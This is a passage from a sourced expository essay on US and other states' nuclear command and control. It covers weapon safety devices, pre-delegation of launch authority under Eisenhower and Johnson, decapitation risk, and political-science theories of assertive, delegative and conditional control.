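Two strong links are slightly less reliable than one, because a proper order has to open both. A garbled version of a genuine signal can also lock a device that allows only one try. Sandia Lab News (2013) describes the aim as better safety "without compromising their reliability", and engineers made the second generation simpler, with fewer parts, partly to make it more reliable. The weak link barely reduces reliability, because it fails only in conditions where nobody was counting on the weapon to work.

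Space was a greater obstacle, since many older weapons had little or no room for strong links. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon had safety problems serious enough that they should be retired or modified. Around 1990 only about half of the stockpile had the new design. The warhead of a short-range missile that B-52s carried on alert was among those without it, and late in 1990 Defense Secretary Richard Cheney banned crews from loading the missile in peacetime.

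### The Polaris warhead

The W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, had a device that made accidents less likely but left many of the weapons unable to work. The warhead's designers had not made it one-point safe before a moratorium stopped American nuclear tests in 1958. Without tests they could not develop a new primary, the fission bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb, so they added a mechanical safing device that prevented a nuclear yield until the weapon armed. Similar devices had worked in other weapons, and the designers were confident in this one.

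Then the mechanism began to corrode. In many of the warheads that inspectors sampled, it would not complete the arming operation. A large share of the force would therefore have been duds, and that share grew as the warheads aged. The designers have publicly called the share large but have not given a percentage.

Corrosion threatened the always requirement the same way the Goldsboro crash threatened the never requirement, by making many failures likely from a single cause. If half the warheads were duds and the failures were independent, two missiles aimed at the same target would give a 75% chance that at least one warhead worked. But two warheads of the same age in the same submarine might well corrode together, and then the second missile would add much less. Submarines were also the part of the force planners most expected to survive a Soviet first strike.

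Engineers fixed the fault by replacing the primary with one already known to be one-point safe, which made the moving part unnecessary, and confirmed the new design in a nuclear test. In his 1967 letter, Howard wrote that the audience for any proposal for more mechanical safing was "pained by recent evidence" that such safing made weapons less reliable. He did not name the W47, though the description fits. Howard suggested that designers protect a warhead only at the stages where it was in danger. A missile warhead might need an extra device in transit but not in its silo, so the device could go in the shipping container, where it could not stop the missile from working.

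### Where the trade-off remained

Using a safer explosive could make a warhead less reliable, but a redesign could sometimes fix the problem. After two explosive accidents killed six people at Los Alamos in 1959, the laboratory replaced the explosive in its W52 missile warhead with a less sensitive one. The testing moratorium prevented a nuclear test, so the warhead entered service in April 1962 based on calculations and non-nuclear experiments. When Los Alamos finally tested the warhead, it produced only a fraction of its expected yield. Within three months, a redesign restored the yield while keeping the safer explosive.

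More testing could not remove the tradeoff between safety and performance in the W88, a warhead for the Trident submarine missile. In the 1980s safety experts wanted the W88 to use an explosive that is very hard to set off by accident. This explosive was heavier, so the Navy would have had to accept a shorter range or fewer warheads on each missile. Burr recounts that the Navy overruled the experts and reviewed its handling procedures instead.

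The new Polaris primary and the removal of the Mk 39's lanyards most clearly helped to meet both demands. Strong and weak links come close to doing so because they respond to differences between an accident and a proper order, though they make the weapon slightly less reliable. PALs greatly reduced the danger of theft and of unauthorised use by allies, but they made the weapon depend on receiving a code, so their effect on the always requirement depends on how good communications are. With sealed pits and the airborne alert, the United States had accepted more danger of accidents in exchange for faster or surer retaliation.

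R. N. Brodie, who wrote the 1987 Sandia history, thought some danger would remain whatever the engineers did. As long as the military kept fully assembled weapons on combat-ready systems, he wrote, the country could not claim "in an absolute sense" that it took every action to ensure their safety.

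## Who can fire if the leadership is dead or cut off?

A safe and reliable bomb is no deterrent if an enemy can kill everyone entitled to order its use. Strategists call it decapitation when an attack kills the leadership or cuts it off, so that nobody can give an order. Decapitation is the hardest test of the always requirement because the attacker can leave most of the weapons alone. In *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Press (2019) estimates that an attack on American nuclear forces would have to hit about 500 targets, most of them missile silos, whereas the command system probably has only a few dozen critical sites. Press points out that merely delaying a warning or an order may be enough if other weapons are already on their way to the silos and airfields.

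Leaders would have little time to respond to an attack. A U.S. Senate committee print from the 96th Congress (1979–81) gave the flight time of a land-based missile as about 30 minutes. Missiles from submarines would arrive sooner and could destroy much of the ground-based warning and command system, leaving the country dependent mainly on aircraft that had taken off in time. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that a president in Washington could command the forces until the attack hit or try to escape, "but not both", as quoted by Feaver and Geers.

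### Keeping someone in command

One answer is to ensure that an order can still be sent. By 1957 a naval aide was carrying a locked satchel for the president, the forerunner of today's "football". According to Arms Control Today (2025), it held emergency documents, including authorisations for nuclear use. Strategic Air Command later kept a command post in the air around the clock. Once such aircraft could launch Minuteman missiles, Soviet planners had to aim at every silo and could no longer disable the force by hitting only the underground launch centres.

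These measures help a president who is alive but cut off from the usual channels. If the president is dead, officers in an aircraft can relay an order but have no authority to issue one. Feaver and Geers add that a network able to survive every worst case would be prohibitively expensive and might be impossible to build.

If the president dies, the Constitution and an act of 1947 pass the president's powers, including the authority to order a nuclear strike, to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the cabinet. An attack on Washington might kill many of these people at once, and Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful would be ready to manage a nuclear war. The survivor would also have to convince the military of his or her identity. In 2017 a vice admiral at Strategic Command asked its lawyers about delegating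 the authority to release nuclear weapons. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) reproduces their reply, which discusses who would hold the president's powers and how to authenticate that person, though censors removed most of the analysis.

Officials have not always planned to follow the legal order of succession. In March 1964 the United States had no vice president, because Lyndon Johnson had become president after Kennedy's death. Johnson's military aide noted at a meeting with the Joint Chiefs that if commanders could reach neither a president nor a vice president, the "power" would go to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. Burr (2012) points out in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that the Speaker of the House was next in line by law.

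Devolution of military command would formalize that shortcut. Command would pass from the president to the secretary of defense, then to the next most senior officer, and so on down. Feaver and Geers doubt that civilian leaders would hand over so much power automatically, or that the Supreme Court would necessarily allow it. They also warn of "multiple presidents". If a general takes command because the secretary of defense is out of contact, and the secretary's radio link then returns but works only intermittently, crews could receive contradictory orders from two people who each believe they are in charge.

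Under pre-delegation, the president decides in advance which commanders may use nuclear weapons, and under what conditions, if no decision can come from the leadership. No office changes hands, and the authority lapses when contact returns. Feaver and Geers prefer pre-delegation to succession and devolution because it is simple and nearly free. They also think it has a firmer legal basis, since the commander carries out an instruction the president gave.

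### Eisenhower's instructions

Eisenhower first approved an authorisation for air defence, in April 1956. In May 1957 he approved a broader one for cases in which the "urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or a successor. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, describes a February 1957 draft that would have limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

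Officials then spent more than two years turning the authorisation into instructions, and Eisenhower worked on the wording himself. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) recounts that Eisenhower thought giving the decision to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". In December 1958 he did not want senior commanders to pass their authority down, for instance to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. He approved the instructions in late 1959, and revisions continued until May 1960. The commanders who held the authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven people to read the text, and each would have to certify that he had shown it to nobody else.

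McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, summarised the instructions in a September 1964 memorandum that the National Security Archive later published. Without consulting the president, senior commanders could use nuclear weapons against threatening military targets, such as incoming bombers, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas. If Soviet forces attacked American troops abroad, a commander had to make every effort to consult the president, so far as this was "consistent with the preservation of his command". If that failed, he could strike the attacking forces, but not Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. If Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command was to order an attack on the Soviet Union.

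The attack on troops abroad could be nuclear or conventional. Burr notes that the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if Warsaw Pact armies had overwhelmed American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons.

A commander who lost contact with Washington also had to work out whether it had been destroyed. The Joint Chiefs warned the head of Strategic Air Command that nobody must assume the authority to fire "through accident or misinformation", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. They told his counterpart in the Atlantic to prepare every possible means of communication in advance and try them all. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only if they all failed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*.

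Much of the surrounding text is still secret and may contain further checks, but in the released passage, silence from Washington counts as evidence of an attack. Equipment failure could also cause that silence. Trying more channels makes this explanation less likely, provided that no single fault can disable them all. The Atlantic commander also had to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. This gave a president who turned out to be alive some chance of stopping the bombers, but missiles could not be recalled.

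### Furtherance

By 1964 the arrangement had a code name, Furtherance. That March, Johnson approved an updated version, which he understood to be basically what Eisenhower had approved and Kennedy had kept. On 14 October 1968, his secretary of defense, Clark Clifford, recommended three changes. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) records them.

The existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked. Clifford wanted the response to target one country or the other, and to allow a limited response, since the attack might be accidental. He also wanted commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons instead of the nuclear weapons the plan called for. The third change was to issue two documents instead of one. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the revision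 essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

The notes record that the planned answer to a conventional attack was nuclear, but not that it was the full response. Burr's conclusion, that the old instructions required a full-scale nuclear counter-attack even after a conventional strike, is therefore slightly stronger than the notes support. According to Bundy's 1964 summary, only the attacking forces could be targeted when the fighting was overseas. On either reading, a general acting for a dead president had cruder options than the president would have had. Since the early 1960s the main nuclear war plan had let a president spare any country on the target list, but the Furtherance instructions apparently contained no such provision for China until 1968.

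Later presidents kept some version of the arrangement. On 9 August 1974, the day he took office, Gerald Ford put into effect emergency instructions that dated from Eisenhower's time, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Feaver and Geers report that the government planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the pre-delegated authority, but they cite Feaver's earlier book rather than a released order. Knight-Boyle dates the last commander's loss of formal authority to 1992, which would fit a partial revocation in 1976.

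The public does not know whether any pre-delegation exists today. Burr says that plans for keeping the government running, which protect others in the line of succession, may have replaced it. The lawyers' 2017 reply shows that a senior officer was still asking about delegation, but the released parts do not reveal whether any was in force.

### Why a false order would look real

Feaver and Geers's most serious objection to pre-delegation is that a commander who has this authority can make an unauthorised launch order look authorised to everyone below him. Pre-delegation is meant for a time when political leaders cannot communicate, so the commander cannot depend on a code that only they can send. He must already have everything he needs to issue a valid order. His subordinates can check that the message is authentic, but they cannot check whether the president is dead or whether the other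 conditions for using the authority are met. If they had to confirm this with Washington, the arrangement would fail in the situation it was made for.

This defeats safeguards that work well against a rogue crew. Two officers in a launch centre can each examine the order, find it genuine and turn their keys without breaking any rule. Adding a third officer wouldn't help, because that officer would rely on the same message.

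Something similar happened in Moscow in 1991 without any pre-delegation. In a chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais's *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013), Feaver writes that the coup leaders could briefly have given apparently authoritative orders to change the alert level, and perhaps even to launch. To officers lower in the chain of command, the only thing wrong with such an order might have been who sent it.

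A hypothetical example shows what a government gains and risks by delegating the authority to fire. Suppose that after a surprise attack the president can give an order with probability 0.3, and each of seven commanders can with probability 0.4. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the eight can give an order is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6⁷, or about 0.98, compared with 0.3 for the president alone. But suppose each commander also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of giving an order without good cause, through malice or a mistake. Together, the seven add a risk of about 7 in 10,000 in every year of peace, while the benefit comes only if an attack happens or if fear of retaliation prevents one.

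Feaver and Geers consider the risk tolerable if commanders act with complete integrity, and they note that the nuclear forces invest heavily in ensuring it. They also list practical difficulties. The instructions need some flexibility because nobody can foresee every situation, but presidents are especially reluctant to leave room for interpretation with nuclear weapons. Returning authority to civilians is simple in principle but could be very difficult during a fast-moving war.

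### Submarine crews

A government can prepare for the loss of its leadership by giving commanders the technical ability to launch while keeping the authority to order a launch. Tertrais, in the volume he edited with Sokolski, writes that American and Soviet missile submarine commanders could technically launch without outside input until the early 1990s, and that British commanders still can. But Knight-Boyle dates the change for American crews to 1997.

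American crews were able to fire without a valid order but still had no authority to do so. Press explains that this ability matters because dispersing weapons protects them from a disarming attack only if the ability to launch is dispersed too. Otherwise, the enemy can disable them all by killing the leaders.

The crews' ability to fire without authority probably had some deterrent value, because a Soviet planner could not be sure that sailors whose country had just been destroyed would obey the rule against firing. But the never requirement depended on those same sailors and on the procedures that made them act together. A crew could fire only the missiles on its own boat, whereas a commander who could issue valid orders might set off a much larger attack.

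A general who had the authority to fire but lacked the code could not have used a weapon locked by a PAL. After an attack, somebody must have both the authority and the ability to fire, or be able to get whichever is missing from someone else. When American submarines began to need a code from outside, their crews became more dependent on communications and on whoever held the code.

### Air defence and secrecy

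Feaver and Geers find the case for pre-delegation much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-armed missiles for shooting down bombers. These are useful for only a few minutes, so waiting for permission could easily lose the chance to fire. A mistaken shot would explode mainly over the United States or Canada, which puts less pressure on the other side to escalate than an explosion on its own soil. In the earlier formula, a false negative does more harm and a false positive does less, so the commander can reasonably act on weaker evidence. Eisenhower reasoned similarly when he called advance authority against military targets far from civilians "a very much less serious matter".

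Even defensive use was serious for the allies underneath. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, worried that the instructions would leak and that allied governments would restrict the use of nuclear weapons or try to expel American forces. The line between defence and attack was also less clear than the word "defensive" suggests. According to Bundy's summary, commanders could attack submarines that were about to launch missiles at the United States. An officer who wrongly believed a Soviet submarine was about to launch could have started a nuclear war by sinking it.

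Governments must also decide how much to reveal. An enemy that believes killing the president will prevent retaliation may be tempted to try, so it helps if the enemy knows that others can give the order. But if it learns who they are, where they work and how they confirm that Washington has been destroyed, it can plan to kill or confuse them too. Feaver and Geers describe Britain's solution, which is a handwritten letter from the prime minister, locked in a safe on each missile submarine, with instructions for a nuclear war. An enemy knows that the letter exists but not what it tells the captain to do.

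The United States revealed much less, though General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command told Congress that he had "conditional authority". In 1977 Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, described the delegations to reporters. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) later provided documentary proof. While the instructions were secret, they could make retaliation more likely, but they could deter Soviet leaders only to the extent that those leaders guessed they existed.

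### Did pre-delegation strengthen civilian control?

Feaver and Geers write that pre-delegation appears to reinforce civilian control, because the president can make the conditions as strict or as loose as he likes and can take command again when communications return. Their argument is persuasive if the alternative is a general with no instructions. In 1957 Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. Eisenhower later approved instructions much narrower than what LeMay described, allowing retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States.

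But written controls work only if civilian leaders pay attention to them. Johnson approved the Furtherance instructions in March 1964 and took more than four years to remove features that his own adviser called dangerous. If he had died in an attack during that time, a commander following the instructions might have struck China for something the Soviet Union had done. Feaver and Geers themselves say their case holds only if political leaders fully understand what they have delegated.

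Killing the seven commanders would also have decapitated the command, so they needed substitutes. The 1968 instructions provided for the most important commanders to pass on their "personal authority" if they became unavailable. Ellsberg went much further, claiming that officers as junior as major had held presidential authority to order a nuclear attack, according to NZPA's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*. The released documents do not confirm this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's concern about sub-delegation, but too much of the text is missing to rule it out.

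Civilian control in a democracy also means that legislators and voters can hold the president to account. A law review article, *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* (2024), argues that presidents' delegations of such powers have sometimes departed from limits set by Congress. Feaver and Geers note that the government should publish presidential delegations in its official register but never did so for nuclear weapons. After Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election, spoke about pre-delegation, Johnson denied that any commander had such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

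## Why do states strike the balance in different places?

British submarine crews carry everything they need to launch their missiles, while American crews have needed a code from outside the submarine since the 1990s. According to Arceneaux's *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, India kept its warheads in pieces for much of its nuclear history, with one civilian agency holding the nuclear cores and another the detonators. All three countries are democracies whose armed forces accept civilian rule, and all want weapons that always work and never go off by mistake. Since the early 1990s, political scientists have tried to explain why such countries control their weapons so differently.

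### Time pressure and civil-military relations

In *Guarding the Guardians*, Feaver described assertive and delegative control as two ways of dealing with the dilemma. Delegative control, unlike assertive control, lets a unit fire even if it hears nothing from its leaders, and strategists say such a force may "fail deadly". Most countries fall somewhere between these extremes, and a country's position can change. In the late 1940s the civilian Atomic Energy Commission had custody of America's bombs. Most of them passed to the military during the 1950s, and from the 1960s coded locks restored some of Washington's control.

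Outsiders infer how a country strikes the balance from several signs. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, uses the state of the warheads (in pieces or attached to missiles), the presence of coded locks, and the amount of detail in commanders' procedures. Detailed procedures count as a sign of assertive control because they leave officers less to decide, but they work badly in a crisis nobody foresaw. None of these signs shows whether civilians are in charge, because where generals run the government, the political leaders who keep control of the weapons are soldiers.

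Feaver next turned to countries that had recently built nuclear weapons or might soon do so. Reliable data on their command systems were scarce, so in his 1992/93 article, *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, he worked out from general principles what would shape those systems. He wanted others to test his conclusions once they knew more.

One of Feaver's two main factors is time pressure, which he called time-urgency. It is the degree to which leaders need the arsenal to be ready for immediate and rapid use, and it depends on how likely they think war is, how vulnerable their weapons and command system are, and what they want the weapons for. Feaver expected control to be more delegative when time pressure is greater, because assertive control usually adds steps, such as assembling the weapon or sending a code. Suppose an enemy's missiles would arrive in ten minutes and assembly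 takes two hours. A government that fears such an attack can assemble its weapons in advance, hide them well enough that the delay does not matter, or accept that it may lose them.

The other factor is the relationship between civilians and the military before the country has nuclear weapons. Feaver reasoned that whoever already holds power when the weapons arrive will decide who controls them. He called relations stable if the military was strong and fairly autonomous but had kept out of politics, in which case leaders could risk delegating control. Relations were volatile if the country had a history of coups, or if its leaders had politicised the armed forces to control them. Leaders in such a country would keep close control of the weapons, because a general entrusted with them might overthrow the government.

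These factors can conflict. A government with a dangerous neighbour has a reason to delegate, but if its generals are disloyal, it also has a reason not to. Narang asked which factor should prevail in such cases, and under what circumstances. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux, 2019) finds that none of the existing theories answered this question.

### Monitoring and trust

Feaver's later book, *Armed Servants* (2003), explains more fully why trust should matter. It applies principal-agent theory, which economists had developed for relationships such as that between an employer and an employee. Civilian leaders (the principal) give a task to the military (the agent), which knows more about the work and may want something different. Feaver says the military is "working" when it does what civilians asked in the way they asked, and "shirking" when it follows its own preferences, even if it puts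 in great effort. Civilians choose how closely to monitor the military, and officers decide whether to work or shirk partly by judging whether civilians will find out and punish them.

A simplified version shows how trust can take the place of monitoring. Officers have reason to comply when d × c > g, where g is what they gain by doing things their own way, d is the probability that civilians find out, and c is the harm that punishment would do them. If g is 2 and c is 10, civilians must have more than a 20% chance of detecting disobedience. If officers want nearly the same things as civilians, so that g is only 0.1, a chance just above 1% is enough.

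In these terms, assertive control relies on close monitoring, while delegative control relies on g being small. That fits Feaver's earlier claim that leaders who trust their officers will delegate more. The theory also covers both halves of the dilemma, because an officer can shirk by firing without an order or by refusing a valid one.

Outsiders, and even presidents, may misjudge how much control a safeguard provides. If Blair is right about the Minuteman codes, Strategic Air Command accepted the locks that civilians wanted, then set them to a code that made them nearly useless. A civilian checking the safeguards would have had to ask what the code was and who knew it, not just whether the locks were installed.

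Punishment works less well for nuclear weapons than for most of what soldiers do. A president can dismiss a general who overspends or criticises policy in public, and other generals will notice. Dismissing a general who has started a nuclear war would not undo it, and after a successful decapitation there might be nobody left to dismiss him. The product d × c could then be close to zero when an officer's choice mattered most. Civilians can prepare for this by selecting officers who share their preferences, but they may misjudge an officer's character. They can also install locks that take the choice away, but this brings back the danger that a proper order will fail.

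### Are small arsenals easier to control?

In the 1990s, scholars argued about whether the spread of nuclear weapons would make the world safer or more dangerous. Optimists thought new nuclear states would have every reason to look after their weapons. Pessimists thought the superpowers' own record was not reassuring. One of them, Sagan, had a theory of accidents that led him to expect failures even in well-run organisations.

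Jordan Seng made the optimists' case about command and control in *Less Is More* (1997). New nuclear states would be poorer than the superpowers and have cruder technology, but they would also have far fewer weapons. A small arsenal needs only a small organisation, so the leader can choose the few people who handle the weapons and supervise them closely. A few weapons are also easier to hide than thousands, and a government that can hide its weapons has less need to launch them quickly or to let distant commanders decide whether to use them.

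Feaver replied the same year in *Neooptimists and the Enduring Problem of Nuclear Proliferation* that small arsenals still faced the dilemma. He had argued in his earlier article that time pressure would be especially severe for a country with few weapons, little territory and a nuclear-armed enemy, because one surprise attack might destroy everything it had. Close personal supervision also makes decapitation easier.

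Each side is partly right, as some illustrative numbers show. Suppose each weapon has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident each year. An arsenal of 20,000 weapons then has about an 18% chance of at least one accident a year, while an arsenal of 20 has a 1 in 5,000 chance. Now suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each weapon. About 2,000 weapons would survive from the large arsenal, but the small one would have a 12% chance of losing every weapon.

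If hiding the weapons lowers the attacker's chance of finding and destroying each one from 0.9 to 0.5, the chance of losing all 20 falls to about one in a million. Seng's argument therefore depends heavily on concealment. It also assumes that finding one weapon doesn't help the attacker find the others, but a single spy with a list of the hiding places could expose the whole arsenal. Moving the weapons to keep them hidden would create new opportunities for accidents and theft.

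Arceneaux argues that weak command systems undermine an assumption common in the literature on nuclear strategy, that states can easily obtain the ability to retaliate after a first strike. The kind of small organisation Seng describes might prevent misuse well and still collapse in the first hour of a war.

No country outside the two superpowers is known to have had an accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation. This is consistent with Seng's view, but these countries have only about 350 years of nuclear history combined. At the 95% confidence level, that record is also compatible with an annual risk of nearly 1% per country.

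### When do commanders gain the ability to fire?

Seng and Feaver argued mostly about whether leaders would give up control. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, objects that dividing countries into assertive and delegative is static. Every government must eventually hand over the ability to fire, so a country that looks assertive in peacetime may look delegative a week into a crisis. Narang had relied on this division in his earlier book and had become uneasy with it.

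Narang distinguishes four moments at which leaders might hand over the ability to fire. Some do so in peacetime because they trust their crews and procedures. Their main danger is complacency, since small risks add up over decades. A government might also do so in peacetime because it expects its communications to fail as soon as fighting starts and is afraid to wait, though Narang doubts that any country is in that position today.

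Other governments keep tight control in peacetime and loosen it early in a conflict. They typically want nuclear weapons to stop an invasion by a stronger conventional army, so crews near the front must be able to fire even if they lose contact with headquarters. The risk of unauthorised use then rises abruptly, just as crews who may never have handled live nuclear weapons take charge of them during a war.

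A third group of governments might reveal or test a weapon in the middle of a conflict, hoping to frighten a powerful friend into helping them. They may seem to be raising a false alarm if they act too early, and they may lose the war first if they wait too long. Apartheid South Africa had such a plan, which might have required only one test or one bomber pilot to carry out.

Finally, some governments wait until very late to delegate control, perhaps until an enemy has already used nuclear weapons against them. Narang puts China in this group. This policy keeps the risk of unauthorised use low, but the command system has to work after a nuclear attack. Narang points out that the policy therefore requires as much investment in reliable communications as confident delegation in peacetime does.

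A state can also hand over the ability to use its weapons sooner in some parts of its arsenal than in others. It might keep its land-based missiles under central control throughout a war but, when a submarine leaves port, give the crew the ability to fire. This makes it hard to give a whole country one label. Narang places the United States at the end of his scale where states hand over this ability in peacetime, which fits the Cold War better than the present.

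### Arceneaux's three types

Arceneaux turned the idea of timing into a three-type classification, adding conditional control between Feaver's two types. Like Narang, he classifies countries by the ability to fire, regardless of the rules on authority.

| | Delegative | Conditional | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| When commanders gain the ability to fire | In peacetime | Early in a crisis | Late in a crisis |
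| Warheads in peacetime | Assembled and attached to missiles or aircraft | Separate, but close by | Separate and dispersed |
| Coded locks | Few or none | Present, but custodians can bypass them | Extensive |
| Main danger | Accidental or unauthorised use | Unintended escalation | Decapitation |

Arceneaux argues that conditional control, a compromise meant to provide safety in peacetime and readiness when war threatens, creates a danger of its own during the change from one to the other. In satellite images, soldiers attaching warheads to missiles as a precaution look like soldiers preparing to attack, so the enemy may decide to strike first. Political leaders also lose some control over the forces, and generals may be raising readiness while diplomats are trying to reduce tensions. Both sides are short of information during this period and likely to misread each other.

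Arceneaux explains which type a country adopts by asking up to three questions in a fixed order. The first is whether the country has a nearby enemy whose conventional army is decisively stronger and can cross the terrain between them. Such a country has reason to let commanders fire early, because the enemy will then fear that even a limited invasion could turn nuclear.

He next asks whether the government faces serious threats at home, such as coups or armed rebellion. Such threats favour central control, which keeps the weapons away from rivals and lets the rulers use them as a symbol of their authority. A country with a stronger neighbour and a secure government should be delegative. One with a stronger neighbour and an insecure government should be conditional, because it wants central control in peacetime and early release in a crisis. One that faces only threats at home should be assertive.

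If a country has neither problem, the answer depends on how much autonomy its military has. Military organisations tend to want custody of their weapons and freedom to plan their use, and an autonomous military will usually get both. Arceneaux measures autonomy by, for example, who appoints senior commanders and who controls conventional military reform. Measuring it by who controls the nuclear weapons would have made the explanation circular.

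India is his main example of low autonomy. After independence, its civilian leaders abolished the post of commander-in-chief and later built the nuclear programme with scientists and almost no soldiers. Raising the arsenal's readiness takes four steps, from arming the weapons to releasing them to the military, and each needs direct authorisation from the prime minister's office. Arun Prakash, a retired admiral, has called the arrangement "a policy of segregation".

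In his 2015 paper, Arceneaux used India as a counterexample to Feaver's theory. India has had no coup attempt since independence, so its civil-military relations look stable and the theory seems to predict delegative control, but India chose the opposite. This is a problem for Feaver, but a smaller one than it appears, because his definition of stability also required a strong military with a fair degree of autonomy, and India's military stays out of politics but has little autonomy. Arceneaux's later theory in effect splits Feaver's single factor into domestic threats and military autonomy, and each then works in much the direction that Feaver expected.

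Britain is the example of high autonomy. The English Channel and NATO's armies protected it from a quick conventional defeat, and its government was secure. In 1948 the chiefs of staff set up a committee of senior officers to plan for nuclear weapons, and the air force obtained custody of all the components. Control stayed delegative after the Soviet Union collapsed, which Arceneaux takes as evidence that vulnerability to nuclear attack doesn't explain it. This evidence is only suggestive, because a few warheads could still destroy the British government, so a submarine captain may need the ability to act alone as much as one did in 1980.

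The theories differ most clearly over what Pakistan would do in a crisis with India. Feaver's factors conflict in this case, since Pakistan has had four successful military takeovers and borders a nuclear-armed rival. In 2015 Arceneaux classed Pakistan as delegative and attributed this to the army's political power. If he was right, unauthorised use would be a danger even in peacetime. Narang expects tight control until the Indian army mobilises. Control would then loosen suddenly as soldiers attached warheads to short-range missiles, and each brigadier with a battery might have to judge alone whether the country was about to fall. In later work Arceneaux agrees about the timing and reclassifies Pakistan as conditional. He cites coded locks that technical teams at the bases can probably bypass, and a former official who wrote that the weapons' custodians must be able to launch even if no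 order reaches them. But he and Narang explain the timing differently. Narang stresses the weapons' battlefield role and Pakistan's fragile communications, so sturdier communications would remove one reason to loosen control quickly. Arceneaux stresses India's stronger army combined with instability in Pakistan. His theory implies that if Pakistan became politically secure while India stayed stronger, commanders would be able to fire even in peacetime, which would make the never requirement harder to meet.

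### What outsiders can know

Arceneaux counts nine of ten cases as correctly predicted by his theory. He lists only eight countries outside the superpowers that have built nuclear weapons, so some country must appear more than once, presumably for different periods. Even if the ten cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the theory's true success rate would run from about 56% to nearly 100%. His questions also lead to five possible end points, which leaves an average of two cases for each, and he had already studied India and Pakistan before he devised the questions. A country that acquires nuclear weapons in future would provide a fairer test.

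Secrecy makes even these few cases uncertain. Narang admits that scholars often infer a country's command arrangements from its nuclear strategy, and that he has done so himself. Such inferences may be reasonable, but they cannot then be evidence that strategy determines command arrangements. Arceneaux, for example, counts North Korea among his nine successes, yet he reasons that Kim Jong Un would probably release control early because North Korean doctrine emphasises striking first. Without North Korea, the score is eight of nine.

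Arceneaux's interviews with retired officers and officials in India, Pakistan and South Africa are the most valuable new evidence in this literature. These people know things that satellites can't see, but they also have reasons to distort the truth. A government that wants to deter an invasion benefits if its enemy believes that local commanders can fire, and also if its allies and citizens believe that nobody can fire without permission. Even officials who describe the written rules sincerely may not know what a battery commander would be able to do after two days of bombing.

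Specialists disagree even about India, one of the better documented cases. India has begun to store some missiles in sealed canisters with the warheads attached, which removes the physical separation that once made its control clearly assertive. The officials Arceneaux interviewed expect codes and civilian oversight to keep control just as tight, but Narang thinks India may now be moving towards handing over the ability to fire earlier in a conflict.

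The greatest gap in the evidence concerns crises. Theories of timing predict what leaders will do as a war approaches, but nuclear forces rarely leave their peacetime routine, so outsiders can observe little else. Military exercises offer a partial view. Narang cites reports that Chinese units regularly practise attaching and releasing warheads as if China had already suffered a nuclear attack. A government that meant to wait would rehearse this, but so would one that wanted others to think it would wait.

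## How well have military organisations met both demands?

Outsiders mostly have to guess how Chinese or Pakistani crews would behave under pressure, but declassified files show how American crews behaved. Two schools of organisation theory disagree about what to expect from those files.

According to high reliability theory, a well-run organisation can handle dangerous technology almost without serious accidents. Such an organisation installs backups, learns from its mistakes, and trains its members until care becomes a habit. According to normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow developed from cases such as nuclear power plants and oil tankers, some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex: their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily follow. They are also tightly coupled, so one step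 follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack for catching a fault.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, Sagan argues that nuclear forces have both features. Large arsenals are necessarily complex, and their command systems are designed to be tightly coupled so that they can retaliate promptly. If he is right, efforts to meet the always requirement help cause accidents that violate the never requirement.

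Sagan added internal politics to Perrow's theory. Commanders want safety, but they may also want bigger units, more output and promotion. After an accident they may add a backup mainly to show they are doing something. Firing an operator usually costs less than changing a dangerous procedure, and operators who know this have good reason to keep quiet about mistakes. A strong shared culture can make this worse if people hide faults to protect the organisation's reputation.

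### Sagan's test

Sagan chose the American forces because they should have been a hard test of his pessimism. They were highly professional and under firm civilian control, so any problems he found there would probably be worse elsewhere. No accidental war had occurred, so he studied near-accidents. *The Limits of Safety* covers the handling of weapons and warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the 1968 bomber crash at Thule, and what the commands learned from their mistakes.

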